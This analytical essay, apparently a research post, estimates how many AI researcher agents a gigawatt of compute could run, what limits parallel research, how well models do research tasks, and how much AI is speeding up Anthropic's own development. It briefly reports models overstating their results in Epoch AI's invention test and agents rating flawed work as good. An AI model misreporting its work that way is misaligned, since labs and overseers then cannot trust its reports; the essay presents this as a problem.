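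Even less is known about how much of a research budget goes to running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues list how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and inference as one of the subject's biggest unknowns, and they ask AI companies to publish it. Still, the third premise of the committed-compute argument looks fairly safe for the next year or two. The leading companies' compute is growing so quickly that research could lose a good part of its share and still have far more chips than before.

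### How many AI researchers a gigawatt could run

The number of AI researchers that one new gigawatt could support depends on how many chips it powers, what share of those chips run AI researchers, how many tokens each chip produces per second, and how many tokens an AI uses to do an hour of human work.

The number of chips can be calculated from Epoch AI's figures. Nvidia's GB200 draws about 2,090 watts, including its share of the power used by surrounding computer equipment, and performs as much computation as 2.53 H100s.

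The speed at which a chip produces tokens varies with the model, so it has to be estimated. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimated 10 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI, or 116 million a second. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. If half of them produced those tokens, each produced about 133 tokens a second, which scales up to about 336 for a GB200. The true speed is lower if OpenAI's fleet had already grown a lot by the time of the token estimate.

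Chan, Winter and colleagues put an eight-hour working day at 500,000 tokens, or 62,500 tokens an hour. The 20% share of a laboratory's compute that goes to AI researchers is an assumption. It would mean that the laboratory gives half its compute to research and two fifths of that half to AI researchers.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power to chips | 1 GW ÷ 2,090 W | about 478,000 chips |
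| Share running AI researchers | × 20% | about 96,000 chips |
| Chips to tokens | × 336 tokens a second | 32 million tokens a second |
| Tokens per hour | × 3,600 seconds | 116 billion tokens an hour |
| Tokens to agents | ÷ 62,500 tokens an hour | about 1.9 million agents |

These 1.9 million agents would work around the clock, so each day they would get through about 5.6 million human working days.

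Applying the same factor-of-ten uncertainty as Chan, Winter and colleagues to the tokens needed for an hour of work, and varying the share as well, gives the following numbers of agents working at once:

| Share of the gigawatt | 6,250 tokens per hour of work | 62,500 tokens | 625,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 million | 460,000 | 46,000 |
| 20% | 19 million | 1.9 million | 190,000 |
| 50% | 46 million | 4.6 million | 460,000 |

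The highest figure is a thousand times the lowest. The choice of chip matters much less, since a gigawatt of Google's Ironwood TPUs has almost twice the peak speed of a gigawatt of GB200s.

The costs in the middle column may be too low. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculates the cost of a completed task by multiplying the cost of one attempt by the expected number of attempts, which is 1/p for a model that succeeds with probability p. Its representative task for an AI agent takes 72,000 tokens per attempt, most of them input. At a success rate of one in four, a completed task takes 288,000 tokens on average. Even that is a little optimistic, because a model that misreads a task once tends to misread it again. The calculation also leaves out the cost of checking which attempt succeeded, which can be the more expensive part in research.

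Converting the result into dollars supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI cites a 2025 survey price of $3.30 an hour to rent a GB200. At that price, each of the 1.9 million agents would cost 17 cents an hour, which seems very little for the work of an AI researcher. If an hour of useful research took $10 of computing, the same 20% share would support about 32,000 agents. That would still be a very large addition to a research staff of, say, 1,000 people.

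If another 30% of the gigawatt went to the agents' experiments, 1.9 million agents would have one chip for every thirteen of them.

### Why a thousand times the researchers is less than a thousand times the research

Trammell (2026), who heads economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra researchers speed up progress only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks, have them done at the same time and combine the results. The argument starts from a difference between research and manufacturing. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do everything twice, but when two research teams discover the same algorithm, the second discovery adds almost nothing.

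Economists usually allow for some duplication between parallel research efforts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the rate of progress as proportional to R^λ, where R is research output and λ is at most 1. A λ below 1 represents this duplication. Suppose λ is one half, and a laboratory goes from 1,000 human researchers to 1.9 million equally good AI ones, with nothing else holding them back. R rises 1,900-fold, but progress speeds up by the square root of that, about 44-fold.

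Trammell thinks that even this kind of model is too generous, because it lets progress be arbitrarily fast given enough researchers. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, since they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then probably repeat the process. He therefore proposes that effective research input is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers themselves or the "parallelization technology" for dividing, coordinating and merging their work.

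A ceiling on how many agents a laboratory can usefully coordinate would make most of the uncertainty about the number of agents irrelevant. If its tools could usefully coordinate only 50,000 agents, then 190,000, 1.9 million and 19 million agents would all produce the same rate of progress.

One difficulty is that some steps have to happen in order. If a project consists of six two-week experiments, each depending on the result of the one before, a human team that takes a week to interpret each result and set up the next experiment needs 18 weeks. Agents that do this in an hour need slightly over 12. The project goes about one and a half times as fast, and adding a million more agents won't shorten it further, although they could run other projects at the same time. A laboratory also can't avoid the sequence by trying every possibility at once. Trammell points out that a model with 10 trillion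 parameters, even at one bit each, has so many possible settings that light would take longer than the age of the universe to cross the storage needed to hold them.

The remaining difficulty is coordination. A million agents have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and divide themselves sensibly among the promising directions. Copies of one model are likely to divide themselves badly, because they share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

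The long-run outcome depends on how fast the parallelisation technology improves. If it keeps up with the growth in research inputs, the usual predictions of an intelligence explosion are unaffected. If it falls behind the inputs but still improves faster than the technological frontier advances, the explosion comes more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

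Agent teams are getting better at working together, and a well-coordinated team lets one project make good use of more compute. For this reason, Trammell counts Anthropic's development of agent teams as an advance in parallelisation technology. Unlike new staff in any human organisation, new copies of an AI researcher can start with everything the old ones knew, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects these advantages to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. Developers may eventually also make the copies more varied than a human team.

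This reply is fairly strong for the first tens of thousands of agents but weaker for the millions that the chips might support. Trammell believes that parallelisation technology has usually kept pace with growth in research inputs, but those inputs have never grown a thousandfold in a year or two, so history is a poor guide. He proposes an experiment that would provide better evidence, in which larger and larger groups of agents work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when additional agents mostly repeat each other's work.

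A limit on the number of useful agents would also change how a laboratory divides its chips. Running 50,000 agents would take only about half a percent of a gigawatt at 62,500 tokens an hour each, but nearly a third of it at $10 an hour each. In the first case, the laboratory would do better to use the remaining chips for experiments, or to make each agent more capable with a larger model or more time to think. Tadepalli gives a reason to prefer more capable agents to more agents. Standard models imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible. If some research tasks are beyond a model's ability, running more copies of it won't get them done.

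## How much of a researcher's job AI systems can do

The fourth premise of the committed-compute argument is that AI systems can do the research. Some of the best public evidence on this comes from controlled tests that compare models with people. AI systems now usually match or beat skilled people on tasks with a clear target and a quick way to check the result, but they do much worse at finding new ideas or deciding what is worth doing.

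### How METR measures time horizons

A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete. It is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, though the model might need only ten minutes.

METR has experts do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then has a model try each task several times and marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Models fail more often on longer tasks, and METR (2026) fits a curve to the decline, which can be written as:

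chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, it is h × (1/4)^(1/s). The two values of s below are only illustrations, for a model with a horizon of 27 hours:

| Success rate | Longest task if s = 1 | Longest task if s = 0.5 |
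|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 6.75 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 90% | 3 hours | 20 minutes |

A model with a very long horizon may be reliable only on much shorter tasks. Horizon estimates for high success rates are also less certain. METR (2026) explains that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately, so a model that gets better at very long tasks can get a lower estimated 80% horizon.

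In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or increase about tenfold each year.

METR needed harder tasks because the old ones had become too easy for models. Its previous set, introduced in January (METR, 2026), had 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. But timing people on long tasks takes a lot of specialists' work. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours, for example, would take 3,200 hours. Most of the human times in the new set are therefore estimates, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

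*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, examines how much errors in the human completion times matter. METR treats the average time of the successful attempts as exact, even when only a few people tried the task or some of them failed. Allowing for this uncertainty in various ways always changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, because tasks that some experts fail are harder than the successful times suggest. If METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individual testers differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

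Applying that factor to METR's latest figure would put the horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress, which limits how much it matters for a claim about the near term. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. For example, METR may have recruited stronger experts for its harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and distort the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

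Equal proportional increases in the horizon may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes a human. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The usual assumption holds fairly well outside that range, which supports the more recent part of the trend. Even so, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows that four reasonable models fit METR's earlier data equally well but give very different forecasts.

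### Experiments with a clear target

Anthropic runs the same test on every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

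The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up for real training. Code that experts have already optimised leaves much less to gain. Ryan Greenblatt tried a task of this harder kind in the spring of 2026 and described the result in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), published by Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. His AI agents made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments, and were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

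Newer models have improved at this kind of work. METR tests them on a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Largely because of that test, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose). Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a small pilot on a single task, and because everyone had an AI model, it can't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

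Repeating published research is another well-defined task. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a paper and must reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to a perfect score fifteen months later.

In a more ambitious test, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents design their own experiments on an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own score and the score the strong model achieved after training on correct answers. Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and closed roughly 23% of the gap, while the agents closed 97%. If the two scores were 60 and 80, for instance, the humans would have reached about 65 and the agents slightly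 over 79.

The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another, so they did much more than carry out instructions. But they worked for a total of 800 hours, about ten times as long as two people work in a week, and used roughly $18,000 of compute. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, a serious limitation because a laboratory wants methods that work on its largest models. The test shows that agents can search very effectively for whatever raises a given score, but people had already decided, when they wrote the rules, that a higher score would mean a better method.

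Greenblatt argues convincingly that AI does so well at this sort of work because an agent can write its own tests, run them, fix whatever fails and start again. It can make bad decisions and still succeed, because the next round of tests catches most of them. He gave his agents two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years each, and got what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The agents often set poor priorities and tried to stop too early, and the code was of low quality.

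He estimated that on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the best public models of March 2026 had 50% horizons of between a month and several years. His best guess was that these horizons were about 20 times as long as those on METR's tasks, though he thought well over 100 times was plausible. On randomly chosen tasks from inside AI companies, he thought horizons were a half to a third as long as on METR's. METR's figure therefore describes only its own mix of tasks, and the same model's horizon can be very different on other work.

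### Ideas, choices and work that is hard to check

Much of a research scientist's work has no test that an agent can run every few minutes. The table sorts some common research tasks by how easy it is to notice a mistake. All but the last row follow Greenblatt's account.

| Research task | What it takes to find a mistake |
|---|---|
| Building an experiment from a precise specification | Small runs against a version known to be correct |
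| Building a well-specified internal tool | Ordinary software tests |
| Trying out prompts | A cheap benchmark, if a good one exists |
| Making practice tasks for reinforcement learning | Careful inspection, since a flawed task can look reasonable |
| Optimising a full-scale training run | Expensive experiments |
| Choosing a research direction | Months of work, and the answer may still be unclear |

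The first three rows are mostly engineers' work. Evidence about the others is thinner, partly because they are harder to turn into tests.

One of Anthropic's tests measures how well models choose the next step in research. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had taken a detour while working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

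Anthropic chose these moments because the human had done badly, so the score can't show that the model has better judgement than the researchers. In a separate set of 127 moments where the human's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If these two sets represented all of a researcher's decisions, and Mythos Preview scored 64% on the first and 20% on the second, the judge would prefer its suggestions more than half the time only if more than two thirds of the decisions were detours. The increase from 51% to 64% is better evidence, since the moments and the human choices stayed the same while the models changed.

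Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen (Owen 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results when they wrote them up, which is a separate problem because a laboratory that hands over its research has to be able to trust the reports it gets back.

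These scores are far below the 97% that the Claude agents achieved on weak-to-strong supervision, partly because the baselines were different. Anthropic's agents had to beat two people who had spent a week on the problem, while the models Epoch AI tested had to match a method chosen because it had already proved good. Most human researchers would probably also fail to match that method if they had to start from scratch, so a score of 15% does not mean that a model is 15% as good as a typical researcher. Still, laboratories hope their research will produce discoveries like the one Epoch AI chose.

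Poor judgement was the biggest obstacle when Greenblatt tried to automate small AI safety projects in early 2026. On relatively straightforward projects, his agents could complete parts that might take an unaided person from a day to a few weeks. But they made somewhat bad choices and sometimes rated work as good when it wasn't. This is one person's experience, and newer models have since overtaken the ones he used.

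METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models were asked to design new evaluations of AI systems for METR's research. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models are improving at this task. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. There are few tasks of this kind, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

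Epoch AI got a similar result when it tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its index of general ability. Epoch AI studies AI but does not build it, so these tasks only partly resemble those at an AI lab.

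### Why models do worse on a laboratory's own tasks

OpenAI has published success rates for research tasks that its staff delegate to agents. The tasks are real work, but this is not a controlled test, because employees choose what to delegate and no human does the same task for comparison. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models. Some engineering is evidently still hard for AI, even though code is usually easier to check than ideas.

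If agents complete 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, their 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work is probably around three hours, about a ninth of METR's top figure. The gap is wider at higher success rates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used company data to estimate the length of tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. Faisal gives Naam's results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates derived from METR's data for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam concludes that charts based on METR's tasks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice.

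The factors of 33 and 41 deserve some caution. Naam had no METR measurements for these comparisons and inferred them from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index. A strict success rate is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, for instance because the request was unclear or necessary data did not exist. If one task in ten is impossible, a model has to complete 89% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum. Anthropic's models may do better, but the company has published no comparable data.

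On the rough figures for OpenAI, the 80% horizon is about one-eleventh as long as the 50% horizon. Even if the true gap is much smaller, it probably reflects a real weakness. On METR's curve, a gap this large means that success falls quite slowly as tasks get longer (s is a little under 0.6) and that agents fail at a good many short tasks. Length can't be the main reason they fail at short tasks. Vague goals and missing background knowledge seem more likely, and tests usually remove both. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than real work.

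### Whether research judgement is a lasting gap

Researchers often call the missing ability "taste". It includes choosing problems that matter, knowing which results to trust and recognising a dead end. Anthropic believes humans still have the advantage here.

The way models learn is one reason to expect a lasting gap. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check each answer immediately. A model that gets a result every hour can learn from more than 2,000 successive results in three months. A decision about how to train a large model might produce a single result in that time, and nobody can be sure how the alternatives would have turned out. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI abilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautioned that it may not extend to other work.

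Greenblatt adds that taste does not currently transfer well between fields. Outside the fields that companies train for directly, taste improves mainly through pretraining, which he guesses advances two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. On this view, taste improves but falls further behind execution each year.

Anthropic suggests that taste may be an ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, just as AI learned to explain why a joke is funny after people doubted it could. The analogy is weak on its own, because people have written a great deal about jokes that a model can learn from, while much of what a good researcher knows never gets written down. But laboratories have growing records of research sessions in which later events showed which decisions were good. Anthropic used such records for its next-step test, and a company could in principle train models on them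 too.

The scores support the view that AI systems will acquire judgement late. Models got better at choosing the next step within five months and at designing evaluations within a year. Neither trend has levelled off, but both are short, and the next-step scores come from Anthropic, which used another copy of Claude to judge its own models. METR measured its doubling time of 3.6 months on tasks with checkable answers, so it would be a mistake to apply it to judgement.

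### How much of AI progress needs judgement

AI might speed up research a great deal even if it never acquired good judgement. Like Ball, Anthropic thinks that most progress comes in small steps, and that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. It thinks setting the direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5%, and AI could do the other 95% without taking up any human time, each researcher could direct twenty times as many projects.

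That calculation assumes that people can make twenty times as many decisions in a day, with no loss of quality, once they no longer have to do the work themselves. This is doubtful, because researchers develop much of their judgement by running experiments and seeing them fail, and every extra project produces results that somebody has to assess. At Anthropic, people already can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

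Greenblatt partly agrees with Anthropic. He thinks a lot of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, and that very fast engineers with mediocre taste would speed it up considerably. He often made up for his agents' poor choices by having them do a project much more thoroughly than a person would, including a lot of low-value work. This makes sense when experiments require few resources.

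Making up for weaker ideas by trying more of them works badly when experiments are expensive. If one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in fifty of an AI system's, the researcher needs five experiments on average to find an improvement and the AI needs fifty. At $10 per experiment, the AI's extra experiments cost $450, which a laboratory would happily pay to save a researcher's afternoon. At $100,000 per experiment, they cost $4.5 million. Greenblatt points out that using costly experiments more efficiently than the best human experts amounts to having research taste as good as theirs. In the spring of 2026, he thought that was at least several years away at the current rate of progress.

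How much judgement matters depends on which discoveries a laboratory needs. Small experiments can reveal many efficiency improvements, and AI can make up for weak ideas in these experiments by trying more of them. Changes that help only very large models are the hardest to find by trying many ideas, because each attempt uses so much compute.

The fourth premise therefore already holds for partial self-improvement, since AI systems can do a large part of the engineering and run well-specified experiments on their own. The evidence does not yet support it for full self-improvement. After testing an early version of Mythos 5.2 in September, METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain. Epoch AI's invention test would be a good way to see when that changes, but each method can be used only once. Two newer models did better on the test without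 fully solving it, but both already knew about the human method, so we can't tell from their scores whether they could have invented it. New tests will need human discoveries that the models have never seen.

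## How much AI is already speeding up its own development

Tests on single tasks can't show how much faster a whole company's research is going, because researchers also spend time waiting for experiments, arguing about results and fixing what went wrong. The most direct evidence of a company-wide speedup is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI is the main reason. Anthropic did not let METR publish most of the evidence.

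METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to its Anthropic study for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, but they did see those models' scores.

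The doubling applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Progress on vaguer work may have sped up less. METR also said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and its staff disagreed about the number.

### From benchmark scores to a rate of progress

The main evidence that METR could publish is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index is necessary because no single benchmark can track several years of models. Early models score close to zero on hard benchmarks, and recent models score close to 100% on easy ones.

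Epoch AI's method is to fit all the scores together. Each model gets an ability, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, chosen so that this formula comes as close as possible to the real results:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.1, a model ten points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one twenty points above should score 88%. The second ten points add less to the score because it is approaching 100%, but they count as much as the first ten on the index. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests.

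METR then found that Anthropic's models have gained points on the index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, puts the recent trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

The confidence interval accounts for noise in the data but not for uncertainty about how to analyse it. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied the analysis. Outside commentators have shown how two analytical choices can affect the estimates.

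The estimate depends partly on which models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised Anthropic's earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Including them makes sense, since a company that holds back its best models would otherwise appear to be making no progress. But it could also exaggerate the change. If the recent data include models before their release and the older data do not, the recent models appear earlier than they would have under the old practice, which makes the trend line steeper even if nothing else has changed.

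Forecasts also depend on whether some of the recent gain was a one-off jump. Anthropic's Mythos models are a class above its Opus models, and dprkay found that a sudden jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the chart quite well. METR's assessment rules out a jump with no change in slope, but not this combination. If 5 of the 29 points came from a one-off jump, the continuing pace would be 24 points a year, about 1.6 times the old one. That would still be a considerable acceleration, but a forecast based on 29 points would overestimate next year's progress.

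The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, and 1.4 would be the better estimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case comparing them with other developers' models understates Anthropic's progress, and 1.9 would be better. The public data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

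### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, the figure for AI alone is about 1.3. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which was much too low if the 1.9 estimate is right but nearly correct if the 1.4 estimate is.

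Another possible explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic started using more computing power, since larger training runs produce better models even if AI contributes nothing to the research. METR had the company's data on compute for each stage of training, and said it could "confidently" rule out that growth in training compute had sped up enough to account for the change, Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This doesn't rule out the effect of compute used for experiments, which some researchers think explains part of the acceleration.

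A better rival explanation is that Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, only a year later. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which this method trains to work through a problem before answering. Nobody attributes that speed-up to AI assistance, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but showed one of similar size in late 2025. If AI agents had caused a second doubling on top of the first, the industry's best models should now be improving four times as fast as they were before 2024, and nostalgebraist finds that they are not.

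METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and its 80% figure refers to what keeps progress fast now. But a sustained fast pace does not by itself show that AI is the cause, since OpenAI's pace also stayed high after 2024. METR must have had other reasons, and Ajeya Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic redacted them. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

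Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk and to say which findings depended on redacted evidence. METR also warned that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

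The 80% figure is therefore expert testimony that outsiders can't check. It deserves some weight, partly because METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration before they saw the data. But readers who have only the public evidence can't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, and a cautious reader might put the progress multiplier between about 1.2 and 2.

People still direct AI development. As METR understands it, AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it soon might. METR also found no shortage of computing power or data that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding as well.

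### Code counts and staff estimates

Anthropic has published some figures of its own, mostly in *When AI builds itself*. None of them measures research progress directly, and each can mislead in both directions:

| Measure | Figure | Why it may be too high | Why it may be too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | over 80% in May 2026 | Routine code counts as much as difficult code | Help with design or a throwaway experiment leaves no merged code |
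| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2021–2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | AI may write longer code, or code that nobody needed much | Better code of the same length adds nothing |
| Staff estimates of their own output | median of 4 times, March 2026 | People often overrate the help they get | The question left out projects they would not have done without AI |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026 | Another copy of Claude judges the sessions | Staff may give newer models harder problems |

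The two figures for code are not fully consistent. If Claude wrote 80% of eight times as much code, people would still be writing 1.6 times as much as the whole team did before. That seems unlikely at a company where one employee reported writing no code for about five months. Either Claude's share is well above 80%, or the eightfold increase includes a lot of unnecessary code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

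Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. He argues that if each line is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, every standard economic model puts the labour uplift from coding agents above 2. If researchers spend half their time coding, the formula from METR's earlier example gives an uplift of 2.8, or 2 if the extra code is worth only half as much per line. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The assumption about quality is doubtful for the earlier part of the period, because many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and only roughly as good by mid-2026.

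Some of the extra work would not have happened without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic would hardly have assigned anyone to do this for four years, because the fixes had some value to the company but were worth less than four years of an engineer's salary. Counting them as four years saved would greatly exaggerate how much faster research is going.

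To avoid this problem, the staff survey asked 130 members of research teams only about projects they would have done anyway. Half estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, or more. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that if the speed-up were literally fourfold, Anthropic would be as happy with its present arrangement as with no AI and staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers it very unlikely that AI is that useful yet.

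Self-reported speedups from AI have grown quickly, but the figures come from groups that answered different questions, so they don't form a proper trend. Posts in *wunan's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, cite a median of 2x and a mean above 3x among Anthropic's heaviest users in November 2025. By November 2026, Cotra was citing informal reports of about 12x from staff with access to internal models. In the earliest survey, the mean was higher than the median because a few people reported very large speedups, and a company's total output doesn't rise much if only a few people speed up.

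METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's surveys before, in a review of the company's February risk report. Anthropic argued in the report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report did not support it. It said that the staff survey was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had looked for full automation and overlooked a large acceleration that might come first.

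### What the developer trials found

METR had reason to distrust such surveys. In early 2025 it ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

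Those programmers used models that are now far out of date, so their slowdown is very little evidence about AI today. But people may still misjudge AI's effect on their speed in the same way. The programmers thought AI cut their working time by 20% when it actually increased it by 19%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19/0.80). If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same factor in March 2026, the fourfold gain they reported was really about 2.7-fold. This correction is crude because the two groups had different jobs and tools, but the result is close to the 2.8 from the code count.

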